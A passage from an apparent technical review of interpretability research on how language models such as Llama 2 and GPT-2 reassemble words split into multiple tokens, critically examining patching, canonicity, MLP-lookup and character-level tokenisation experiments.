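If the vector at the last piece really stands for the word, it should be able to serve as the embedding of a new one-token form. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding words to Llama 2's vocabulary. For each word they took the vector from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could decode it. A vector from inside the network does not lie in the same space as the embeddings, so they fitted a map *T* from layer ℓ to the embedding space, using only tokens already in the vocabulary *V*:

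$$T=\underset{T^{\top}T=I}{\arg\min}\sum_{t\in V}\lVert T\,h_\ell(t)-e_t\rVert^2$$

Here, h<sub>ℓ</sub>(t) is the vector of token *t* at layer ℓ and e<sub>t</sub> is its embedding. The constraint allows *T* to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it, so the map cannot correct each word separately. A second map of the same kind produced the output vectors that the model uses to predict the new tokens. Finally, the researchers trained two correction matrices on 20 million tokens, one for all the new embeddings and one for all the new output vectors, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

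For comparison, they ran the same procedure on each new word but started from the average embedding of its pieces. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct.

| | English Wikipedia | Biomedical abstracts | Arabic Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words decoded, of those tried | 10,100 of 14,100 | 5,400 of 9,500 | 700 of 4,400 |
| New words, averaged pieces | 7.1% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
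| New words, recovered vector | 17.1% | 18.0% | 40.2% |
| All tokens, original model | 52.2% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| All tokens, averaged pieces | 47.3% | 47.9% | 21.1% |
| All tokens, recovered vector | 51.9% | 51.1% | 53.2% |

Since both versions received the same short training, the difference between them comes from the starting vectors. The recovered vectors therefore contain information about the word that the average of its pieces' vectors lacks, and the model can use this information at the input and the output. The new tokens also shortened the texts by 10.5% to 14.5%.

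The replacement reduced prediction accuracy. On the English text, the original model correctly predicted the first piece of the added words 32.2% of the time, while the expanded model predicted either that piece or the new token 28.4% of the time. The test also excludes every word that Patchscopes could not decode, which in Arabic was 84% of those tried. It therefore measures how good the recovered vectors are when the model forms them, but provides little evidence of how often the model forms them.

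Mehta and colleagues repeated the comparison in 14 languages, using topic classification and reading comprehension. For most languages with non-Latin scripts, recovered vectors worked better than averaged embeddings and other common starting points, by around 20 percentage points in several cases. But averaging worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet, and recovered vectors did poorly in languages that the model does not officially support. This seems to conflict with the English results above, but Mehta and colleagues used newer models and then trained the embeddings directly. Such training can repair a poor starting vector, so the lack of an advantage in English does not show that the word vector is missing. The weak results in unsupported languages are more informative, and suggest that a model needs enough exposure to a language to form good word vectors in it.

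### Measuring how well one particular split works

All these results are averages over many words, but how well the model recovers a given word can depend on where it is split. Busigin and Pinter introduced canonicity to measure how well a single split works. It is the late-layer cosine similarity between the split word's vector and the vector of its one-token form at the same layer, whereas the logit-lens test uses the word's embedding as the reference.

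Their validation covered every possible two-piece split of 8,933 English words in Llama 2, without any surrounding text. For each split, they compared the model's next-token predictions with those it made after the one-token form. They measured the difference using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity, the average canonicity was 0.97, the average divergence was 0.09, and the top prediction matched in 78% of cases. In the bottom fifth, the figures were 0.65, 1.86 and 24%. Of the 32 layers, layer 30 had the strongest rank correlation between similarity and divergence (−0.86), so the researchers measure canonicity there.

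The model handles one split of "advanced" well and another badly. After " ad|vanced", its predictions are almost the same as after the unsplit " advanced" (a divergence of 0.05), with continuations such as "technology". After " advance|d", its predictions include "raft" and "iet", evidently because it treats the final "d" as the start of a new word, "draft" or "diet". This second split separates the verb from its ending, so splitting a word at a grammatical boundary does not guarantee that the model will treat the pieces as one word.

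Other words behave the same way. " sh|own" has a canonicity of 0.96 and is followed by much the same words as " shown", whereas " show|n" has a canonicity of 0.29 and its top continuation is "ights", as in "nights". A score of 0.29 is lower than the typical similarity of 0.43 between a split word and a different word that shares one of its pieces. Splits can also fail when the last piece is longer than one letter. " cr|ied" scores only 0.29, compared with 0.92 for " c|ried", and " err|or" scores 0.48, although " po|or", with the same last piece, scores 0.91.

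The high correlation with behaviour arises partly because the vectors are compared so late in the network, where the stream vector largely consists of the model's next-token prediction. Vectors that encode similar predictions will be similar. A high score therefore shows that the split word has much the same effect as its one-token form, but not that the model has identified the same word in the same way.

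Canonicity also requires a word to have a one-token form, which rare words, technical terms and many names lack. Patchscopes can test these words, but only to see whether the model can repeat them.

A low canonicity score does not prove failure either. A model might represent a split word well along different directions from those it uses for the one-token form, and later layers might still use that representation correctly. Canonicity would count this as a partial failure. Some of the 24% of low-scoring splits that lead to the right top prediction may be such cases, although others may be right because the next token is easy to guess.

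### The claim that the MLP retrieves the word

Earlier research describes MLP layers as a kind of memory in which a neuron's input direction acts as a key and its output direction as the stored value. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the word vector comes from an "inner lexicon" in this memory. In their account, early layers gather the pieces at the last position, and the MLP layers then retrieve the whole word.

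To test this, they returned to the words with typos and applied the logit lens to what each MLP layer adds to the stream, instead of to the stream. The correct word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before the stream. For 70% of words, it was the closest match to the output of at least one MLP layer, compared with 66% for the stream. (The paper's introduction gives 85% for the MLP outputs, but the section on the experiment and the project's web page both give 70%.) Within each word, only about 5% of layers matched, or one or two of the 32.

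They then tested the effect of removing those outputs on one-token words with the suffixes "ing", "ion" and "est", split before the suffix as in "eat|ing". Setting the matching MLP outputs to zero reduced the retrieval rate from 85% to 18%, while removing an equal number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. This result is partly circular because the researchers chose the outputs that pointed towards the word's embedding. The stream is a sum that includes these outputs, so removing them was bound to move it away from that embedding.

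A second test avoids the problem by measuring behaviour. The researchers asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names are normally one token. It was right 95% of the time with the name intact and 88% with the name split in two. Removing random MLP outputs lowered the split-name accuracy to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The matching outputs clearly matter for using the word, though removing any MLP output would cause part of the drop.

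These experiments do not establish that the MLP looks the word up. An MLP layer's output would point towards "eating" if the layer recognised the pieces and retrieved a stored vector, but also if it calculated the same vector by combining what attention brought from "eat" with what was already present at "ing". Busigin and Pinter's patching and scaling experiments favour the second account. The evidence also concerns the output of whole layers, each the sum of thousands of neurons' contributions. Even if the MLP does retrieve words, it need not use one neuron per word. Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word and the same word possibly stored in more than one layer.

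## How attention and the MLP rebuild a split word

Kaplan and colleagues found MLP outputs that point towards the whole word, but did not show how the MLP produces them. Busigin and Pinter traced the process component by component in the same model, Llama 2 7B. They compared matched pairs of runs that differed either in what attention could bring to the word's last piece or in the last piece itself.

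### Two kinds of word pair

The researchers built the pairs from two-piece splits of one-token words, again without surrounding text. Each pair contains one split that the model rebuilds well and one that it rebuilds badly, and their canonicity scores differ by at least 0.30.

In 6,409 of the pairs, the last piece is the same. For example, " po|or" scores 0.91 and " err|or" scores 0.48. Both runs start with the embedding of "or" at the last position. An MLP works on one position at a time, so it cannot create a difference there by itself. Any difference must come from " po" or " err", and only attention can carry information from one position to another.

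The other 6,254 pairs share the first piece, as " fo|lder" (0.94) and " fo|od" (0.51) do. Attention reads only from the current and earlier positions, so the stream at " fo" is the same in both runs at every layer. Only the last piece's own embedding differs. However, the last piece also influences how strongly attention reads from earlier positions, so "lder" might take more from " fo" than "od" does. Busigin and Pinter therefore compared the attention outputs directly. In the layer that mattered most, the outputs of the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.74 for words with different first pieces. Since attention adds nearly the same thing to both words, the difference between success and failure must arise mainly in the MLP's response to the last piece.

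The researchers then patched one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one, at the last position. The similarity to the successful word's one-token form is about 0.43 without a patch and 0.95 in the successful run, so a patch that closes 53% of the gap raises it to about 0.71. The table gives the results for Layer 1, the second layer counting from zero.

| Output copied in Layer 1 | Pairs with the same last piece | Pairs with the same first piece |
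|---|---|---|
| Attention | 53% | 1% |
| MLP | at most 28% | 53% |

### What attention carries

When the last piece was the same, no patch before Layer 1 had any effect. Copying the Layer 1 attention output closed 53% of the gap, more than any other component in any layer, and later attention layers added little. The identity of the first piece therefore reaches the last position mainly in the second layer. This patch was unlikely to close the whole gap, because the first position still holds " err" and later layers can still read from it.

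When the first piece was the same, the attention patch closed only 1% of the gap. In the reverse experiment, copying the attention output of a failed run into a successful one lowered canonicity only from 0.94 to 0.92. Attention's output thus depends on the first piece and does not indicate whether the model will rebuild the word.

Two controls show that the 53% is not a side effect of patching. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word, such as " ta|ble", closed 8% of the gap. The researchers also built 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words and paired those with the same second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". A phrase has no one-token form, so they measured similarity to the successful run's own late vector instead. By this measure, the attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for phrases and 50.8% for split words. Layer 1 attention also carries information in ordinary text,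 but the last token depends on it about eight times as much when it completes a word.

Three attention heads account for most of this effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, well above the 24% sum of the separate effects, so the heads reinforce one another. A head's query and key vectors determine which positions it reads, and the value vectors carry the information it reads there. Replacing the value vectors at the first piece reproduced nearly the whole effect, while replacing queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing. The heads attend to the first piece in both " po|or" and " err|or", and the outcome depends on the information they read there.

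The vectors that these heads write point only weakly towards the embedding of the one-token form, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, so 0.053 is a real but small tendency. A much larger value would be surprising, because the value vector at " po" can at best point towards words that start with "po". It would be the same if the word were " po|ol". Even so, splits for which the three heads pointed more towards the right embedding tended to have higher canonicity, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

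All these splits are artificial. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) provides evidence on naturally split words from the same model, without patching. They scored each vector that attention or the MLP adds to the stream by how close it is to the resulting sum. On 1,000 sentences of web text, they found heads in the lower layers that take information from earlier pieces of the same word. These "subword merging heads" are among the most important in their layers when the current token is a later piece of a word, and unimportant otherwise. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 naturally split words. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a word attends strongly to the first piece, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. One-token words attend less to the preceding token at first, and more later. The attention stage therefore seems to operate in ordinary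 text too, although neither study tested whether the processing of these words depends on it.

Ferrando and Voita also warn that patching results depend on the sentence used for comparison. When GPT-2 had to name a year later than a given one, they found that the relevant heads stood out in comparison with a sentence whose year ended in "00", but not with one whose year ended in "01". The percentages above likewise come from pairs that Busigin and Pinter selected for a large difference in success.

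### What the MLP adds

In pairs with the same first piece, copying the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53% of the gap, while patching any other single component closed little of it. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last one.

The 53% probably overstates how much of this is combination. The MLP output from " fo|lder" depends partly on "lder", so the patch also carries information about "lder" alone, which later layers could combine with the " fo" still available. When both words in a pair have the same last piece, the patch can't carry over a new one, and it closed at most 28%, in Layer 2. A cleaner test would copy the output from a different word with the same ending, such as " e|lder", into the run on " fo|od". If the late layers then held "folder" just as often, the patch would be transferring "lder" rather than the combination.

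Both patches changed the model's predictions as well as the similarity scores. After an attention patch, the model's top next-token prediction matched that of the successful word's one-token form in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. After an MLP patch, it matched in 26.8%, up from 1.9%. The successful splits reached 60.4% and 64.0%, and patches from unrelated words only 3.9% and 2.9%. A single patch therefore produced a match less than half as often as a successful split did.

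Ablating the Layer 1 MLP by setting its output at the last piece to zero lowered the canonicity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the Layer 0 MLP output had a similar effect, whereas removing any one MLP output after Layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. The early MLP layers clearly matter most. But 0.78 is far above the 0.43 typical of a different word that shares a piece, so the rest of the network can rebuild much of the word without the Layer 1 MLP.

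### Composition or lookup

Researchers don't yet know whether the MLP turns " po" and "or" into "poor" by retrieving a stored response to this combination or by applying a general transformation that works for many combinations. The answer affects the search for split-token neurons. Stored responses would suggest neurons that each recognise a few words, while a general transformation could spread the representation of every word over most of the layer.

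Busigin and Pinter tested this by multiplying the Layer 1 MLP output by a factor α between 0 and 4. Scaling it at the first piece had almost no effect. At the last piece, canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of α = 1, then declined. They saw no threshold, plateau or step, and conclude that this "rules out a discrete key-value retrieval account" such as that of Kaplan and colleagues.

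The experiment cannot support that conclusion. Each neuron contributes its activation a<sub>i</sub> times its output direction, so after scaling the stream is

$$r+\alpha\sum_i a_i\,w_{\text{out},i}.$$

The factor α applies after the neurons have computed their activations. It changes how much of the output enters the stream, regardless of how that output was produced.

Suppose one neuron is a perfect dictionary entry. Its activation is 1 for " po|or" and 0 for everything else, and its output direction is the vector for "poor". Suppose also that the rest of the stream has the same length as this vector and is at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the stream and "poor" is then

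$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}},$$

which is 0 at α = 0, 0.45 at α = 0.5, 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 2. The curve has no step, although the neuron is all or nothing. (The real curve falls after α = 1, so the real output must contain more than the target direction, or the later layers must cope badly with unusually large inputs. Either could happen with lookup or with composition.) A real MLP can be a lookup table as well. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, constructed MLPs that map stored keys to stored values, and multiplying their output by α would change it just as smoothly.

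The smooth scaling result is limited evidence against a threshold in the later layers. If these layers responded to the word only once enough of the MLP output was present, canonicity should jump at some value of α. However, an average over many words would also look smooth if each word had a different threshold.

The account the experiment was meant to exclude is also stricter than what the other researchers propose. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) built on an earlier suggestion that MLP layers resemble memories, examining what they store in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron. Retrieval in this sense already means blending hundreds of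 graded contributions. Kaplan and colleagues likewise contrast their "soft" lexicon with a key-value dictionary. It remains in dispute whether the contributions belong to particular combinations of pieces.

A suitable test would vary the neurons' input and record their activations. One such test comes from Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by researchers at Google DeepMind. They studied how a model gets from an athlete's two-token name to the right sport. It has to associate "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" with basketball, but not necessarily "Michael Duncan". The simplest neuron for this job computes a logical AND. For a split word, let *p* be 1 if the first piece is " po" and *q* be 1 if the last piece is "or", with both 0 otherwise. A neuron with the activation max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) then activates only when both pieces are present. The researchers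 measured this property with what they call the non-linear excess:

$$E(p,q)-E(\text{not }p,\,q)-E(p,\,\text{not }q)+E(\text{not }p,\,\text{not }q),$$

where *E* is the neuron's average activation under each condition. The AND neuron scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that merely adds the two signals scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Multiplying both neurons' outputs by α leaves the second score at 0 and the first above it, so the excess can separate two cases that respond identically to scaling.

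For athletes, the evidence went against the simplest form of lookup. The Google DeepMind team compared each neuron's excess before and after its activation function, to distinguish neurons that compute an AND from those that pass on the result of an earlier one. The ANDs that neurons computed themselves and sent directly to the output accounted for a median of about 23% of the total effect. Blocking the connections between MLP layers also harmed performance, which suggests that several layers work in sequence. The researchers caution that the neuron comparison is complex and required many subjective choices. Linking a name to a sport is also a different task from joining two pieces into a word, and it took place over five MLP layers. Busigin and Pinter did not examine individual neurons, so their experiments provide no comparable figure for Layer 1 of Llama 2.

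The test words provide a better argument for composition. Artificial splits such as " po|or" hardly ever occur in training, so the model has had little opportunity to store an entry for that exact pair of tokens and must be using something more general. However, it could be recognising the spelling and then retrieving a stored word. A neuron whose input direction represents "starts with *po* and ends with *or*" would work for many splits of "poor", including ones that never occurred in training.

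The two studies also appear to disagree about depth. Kaplan and colleagues found that the MLP contributes from around layers 3 and 4 onwards, and that removing one or two well-chosen MLP outputs stopped most words from emerging. Busigin and Pinter found that no single MLP layer after Layer 3 matters much. Both results could be right if the important layer differs from word to word. Kaplan and colleagues chose the outputs separately for each word, whereas an experiment that removes the same layer for every word averages the effect over many words that do not need that layer. If a layer were important for one word in ten, and removing it lowered their canonicity by 0.2, the average would fall by only 0.02.

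### Words in more than two pieces

When a word is split into two pieces, one attention step can combine them. To test longer splits, Busigin and Pinter cut one-token words into as many as six pieces and paired splits that differ only in the first piece, such as " ant|ic|ipa|tion" and " part|ic|ipa|tion". They copied the whole stream vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, from the successful run into the failed one. The first layer at which this closes 80% of the gap shows when most of the information about the word has reached the last piece.

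Two-piece words reached this level at Layer 2, three-piece words at Layer 5 and six-piece words at Layer 6. The third piece therefore adds three layers, and the next three pieces add one layer in total. The distance between the differing piece and the last piece also matters. In 4,609 pairs of three-piece words that differ only in the middle piece, the pairs reached the same level at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5, because the differing piece is next to the last one.

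Part of the explanation is that the middle pieces pick up information about the first piece and pass it on. To show this, the researchers damaged successful runs by replacing the stream vectors at the middle positions with those from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both runs, so the replacement can do harm only by changing the information those positions have picked up from the first piece.

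In five-piece words, each middle position mattered for a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position. The second position had its greatest effect at Layer 2 in both three-piece and five-piece words, so the timing depends on a position's place in the word, not on the word's length. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words this was 1.6 times the sum of the separate effects, so the middle positions can partly compensate for one another. The remaining 79% suggests that the last piece also reads much of what it needs directly from the first. But the researchers corrupted one layer at a time, and the middle positions could read the first piece again in the next layer, so they may relay more information than these figures suggest.

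These delays limit which layers could contain an invariant neuron. At a word's last piece, a neuron in Layer 3 of Llama 2 can respond to most two-piece words as wholes, but it receives only part of the information about a word split into more pieces. A neuron that responds to the same word whether it is split into two pieces or five must be a few layers deeper.

### Why some models need more layers

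Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests on twelve models from eight families. In every model, attention first moves information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP outputs that matter for the word come during this transfer or just after it. The number of layers this takes varies widely. The table shows the first layer at which patching the stream at the last piece closes 80% of the gap.

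| Model | Positional encoding | Layers in model | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
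| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The models differ in positional encoding, the method that gives attention information about token positions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three methods in the table. Learned absolute encoding adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between the two tokens. ALiBi reduces the attention score by a penalty that grows with distance.

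Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with RoPE can pick out the preceding token immediately, while a model with learned encoding must first compute the distance from two absolute positions. They have not tested this explanation. No other property they compared, including size, training data and tokeniser, separates the two groups. GPT-J and OPT 6.7B are similar in size and share a tokeniser, but GPT-J needs 1 layer and OPT 6.7B needs 10. GPT-Neo had the same training data and tokeniser as GPT-J, but needs 5. However, no two models in the set differ only in positional encoding, and the five with learned encodings come from three families.

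BLOOM complicates the explanation. It uses ALiBi, which makes distance directly available, as RoPE does, but it needs as many layers to rebuild a word split into four pieces as GPT-2 XL, the slowest of the models with learned encodings. The division between RoPE models and those with learned encodings also depends on counting layers in absolute terms. Layer 7 of 48 in GPT-2 XL is proportionally earlier than Layer 3 of 16 in Pythia 1B.

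GPT-2 combines the pieces of a split word slowly, which affects how to interpret its unigram neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons mainly in the first two layers of GPT2-medium. In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the residual stream at the last piece after Layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. If GPT2-medium behaves like these larger models, its early unigram neurons act before the pieces of a split word have been combined. Such a neuron could respond to "on" and "On" as whole tokens but could hardly recognise the same word in pieces.

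### Attention in the weights of GPT-2

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the start of this process in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They worked from the weights of the first attention layer alone, without giving the model any text. In that layer, a token's stream vector is just the sum of its embedding *e* and its position vector *p*, so it is possible to separate what a head's attention owes to each. Before normalisation, the score with which the token at position *i* attends to the token at position *j* is

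$$s_{ij}=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here the matrix *W* and the vector *b* belong to the head, and σ is the factor by which the model rescales each vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. The term e<sub>i</sub>We<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly one token attends to another regardless of their positions, and the terms that contain only position vectors and head weights measure the effect of position.

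The researchers calculated the token term for every possible earlier token in the vocabulary of 50,257. When the current token is "iens", head 7 gives its highest score to " sap", which completes " sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", which completes "Aliens". For "yo", the top token is "Tok". They also tested more broadly whether each head gives high scores to tokens that often precede the current token in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88 and head 11 averaged 0.81. Head 1 averaged only 0.40, because it mostly gives high scores to tokens identical to the current one.

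Some heads attend to several variants of the same piece. Given "yo", head 3 ranks "Tok" first and " Tok" second, and given "iens", head 4 ranks " sap" first and " Sap" third. In these cases, a leading space or a capital makes little difference to where the first attention layer attends. The scores do not measure what the layer then copies from each variant.

One of the position terms increases steadily towards the current position, and another rises and falls in waves. Together they concentrate attention on the last few tokens. In real text, head 7's average attention from position 500 had much the same shape as predicted from the weights. So at least one head in GPT-2's first layer favours tokens that are both close to the current one and likely to belong with it.

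This makes it harder to explain the slowness of the larger GPT-2 models just by the time they need to work out distances. If their first layers resemble the smallest model's, they can favour nearby tokens from the start. That preference may be too broad to single out the right token, or the heads may find the right token but copy information from it that the MLP cannot yet use.

Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that looking at nearby, related tokens is only part of the process. The same heads connect " North" with " Korea", which are separate words, and the scores come from pairs of neighbouring tokens in general. A token that is already a whole word has no pieces to collect, so a complete mechanism also needs a way to switch the search off. The analysis did not find one. The method also does not carry over directly to newer models. Models with RoPE do not add position vectors to the embeddings,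 and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no bias terms like the one behind *b*.

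## What happens when words are split into single letters

The longest splits that Busigin and Pinter tested had six pieces. Splitting text into single letters is the extreme case, and turns "What is natural gas?" into 20 tokens instead of about five. Some models still answer most questions correctly when they are split this way. They might rebuild the words first or work from the letters directly.

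### How much performance survives

Zheng and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses. They compared ordinary input with input split into single letters and input split at random, where every tokenisation finer than the canonical one is equally likely. The table shows how much of its ordinary score each model kept on average.

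| Model | Random splits | Single letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures overstate how much performance the models keep on multiple-choice tests, because guessing also earns points. On ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when words were split into single letters. It kept 43% of its ordinary score, but only 19% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Models that did better on ordinary input also kept more of their performance, and scores generally fell as the splits became finer.

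Splitting words into characters also tends to harm performance more in other languages than in English. When Ghosh and Jyothi split text in 27 languages into single characters, scores fell by an average of 41% in Llama-3.1-8B, 21% in Gemma-3-12B and 16% in Qwen3-8B. The longer input explains only part of the drop. On one benchmark, they used non-canonical splits with almost the same number of tokens as the canonical split, and most of the performance gap remained.

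Splitting words into single letters can improve a model's accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B received letters instead of ordinary tokens, its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting how often a letter appears in a word, from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words whose initials spell a given acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code. The model can therefore make some use of the separate letters, even if it also rebuilds the words.

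### Looking for words among the letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for the rebuilt words inside the model. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they used the logit lens with input embeddings. At each layer and every letter, they kept the five tokens whose embeddings had the largest dot products with the stream vector. Let 𝒯 be the set of distinct tokens in the text's canonical tokenisation, and let 𝒫<sup>(ℓ)</sup> be the set of all tokens that appear in at least one of these top-five lists at layer ℓ. The recovery score is

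$$R^{(\ell)}=\frac{|\mathcal{T}\cap\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

If "What is natural gas?" has five canonical tokens, counting the question mark, and the lists contain all of them except " natural", the score is 4/5, or 80%.

This test is more lenient than the one Kaplan and colleagues used, which required the right embedding to rank first at the word's last piece. Here it can rank anywhere in the top five, at any letter in the text. Few matches would occur by chance, since 100 letters produce at most 500 candidates from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. However, a word could appear in the top five at a position far from its own letters, for example because the model predicts that word next.

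Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a stricter rule. A token *t* now counted only if it appeared in a list at one of its own letters:

$$R_{\text{group}}^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbb{1}\left[t\in\mathcal{P}_{\text{group}}^{(\ell)}(t)\right].$$

Here 𝒫<sub>group</sub>(t) contains only the guesses from the letters of *t*, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The scores fell slightly, which suggests that most of the recovered words appear at the positions of their own letters. The scores' pattern across layers and the order of the models stayed the same. The researchers also varied the length of the lists from one token to 20. Longer lists necessarily gave higher scores, but recovery began at about the same layer.

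Some canonical tokens, such as the question mark, are already a single character, so the formula counts them as recovered whenever their vectors are still close to their own embeddings, although there was nothing to rebuild. Dot products are also larger for longer embeddings. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, the median length of an embedding rises from 0.78 for rare tokens to 1.11 for fairly common ones. If a stream vector has the same cosine similarity to two embeddings of these lengths, its dot product with the longer one is 42% larger. The lists may therefore contain too many common words.

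### Why the scores do not rank the models

Yang and colleagues applied the measure to three instruction-tuned models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for ARC-Easy, with the recovery score from the layer where it was highest.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary tokens | Accuracy, single letters | Change in points | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
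| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

Models that recover more words do not always keep more of their accuracy. On single letters, Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses over 15 times as many accuracy points. Qwen matches Gemma's accuracy with little more than half of Gemma's recovery score. Llama also has a higher recovery score and a larger loss than Qwen on each of the other three question sets.

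Timing may be part of the answer. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers. In Llama, only about a quarter of the canonical tokens are recoverable early, and the rest follow in the middle and late layers, perhaps too late to be useful. The highest score across layers does not show this difference. But Qwen also recovers words in two stages, and it is robust. When Yang and colleagues added smaller Qwen and Gemma models and Mistral-7B, they found that early recovery correlated with robustness within a model family, but no single architectural feature explained the differences between families.

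The score may also miss words that Qwen does represent because, like canonicity, it cannot detect a word that the model stores along a different direction. Or Qwen may not need the missing words to answer the questions. The scores cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Llama's losses may have a simpler explanation: a weaker model may recover a word and still be unable to do much with it. Llama is the smallest of the three models and the weakest on ordinary input, and Zheng and colleagues found that weaker models tend to be less robust.

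Comparisons between models are poor evidence for or against the idea that models depend on recovered words, because the three models differ in too many ways. An experiment that changes the words inside one model is a more direct test.

### Removing a word's direction

Yang and colleagues tried to delete each word from the positions of its letters. At every letter *j* of the word, they used the word's output vector w<sub>t</sub> to change the stream vector h<sub>j</sub> to

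$$h_j-\langle h_j,w_t\rangle\,w_t,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. They did this at a chosen starting layer and at every later layer, and measured the model's accuracy on the questions.

Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers where words first become recoverable. The drop shrank as the starting layer moved later, until there was almost none. In Llama, accuracy fell sharply with an early start, even though few words were recoverable by then, and barely changed when the removal started after most words had become recoverable. The researchers conclude that the model needs the recovered words, especially the early ones, to understand the text.

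The downward trend in the damage is weaker evidence than it looks, because a removal that starts at layer 5 covers the same layers as one that starts at layer 10, plus five more. Unless the extra removals help, the earlier start must do at least as much harm. Nearly any harmful change to the stream would produce the same trend, and early errors also have more layers in which to grow. The lack of damage from late starts is more informative, since it suggests that by then the necessary information has already moved from the letters' positions to the rest of the text, so most of the words that Llama recovers late contribute little to its answers. Finding out which layers matter would require removing the direction in a short window of layers and moving that window through the network.

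The formula has a problem of its own. It removes the component along w<sub>t</sub> exactly only if that vector has length 1. If its length is λ, the component that remains is

$$(1-\lambda^2)$$

times the original. At a length of 0.8, 36% is left. At 1.5, the component changes sign and becomes 25% larger. Repeating the step at every layer would soon eliminate the component in the first case. In the second, it would multiply it by −1.25 each time, apart from what the layers themselves add, and an early start would allow the most repetitions. Yang and colleagues describe the step as a projection onto a direction, so their program may rescale the vectors first, but the printed formula does not.

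The vectors may not have a length of 1. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) measured these lengths in OLMo-1B early in its training. In a version with separate input and output tables, the length of the output vectors increased with a token's frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences, then decreased. The printed formula could therefore make the removal stronger for some words than for others.

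The recovery score uses input embeddings, but the removal uses output vectors. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-3B store both in a single table. Qwen2.5-7B has two separate tables, so the experiment removes a different direction from the one the score used to detect the word. A drop in Qwen's accuracy therefore does not show that the model was using the words the score counted.

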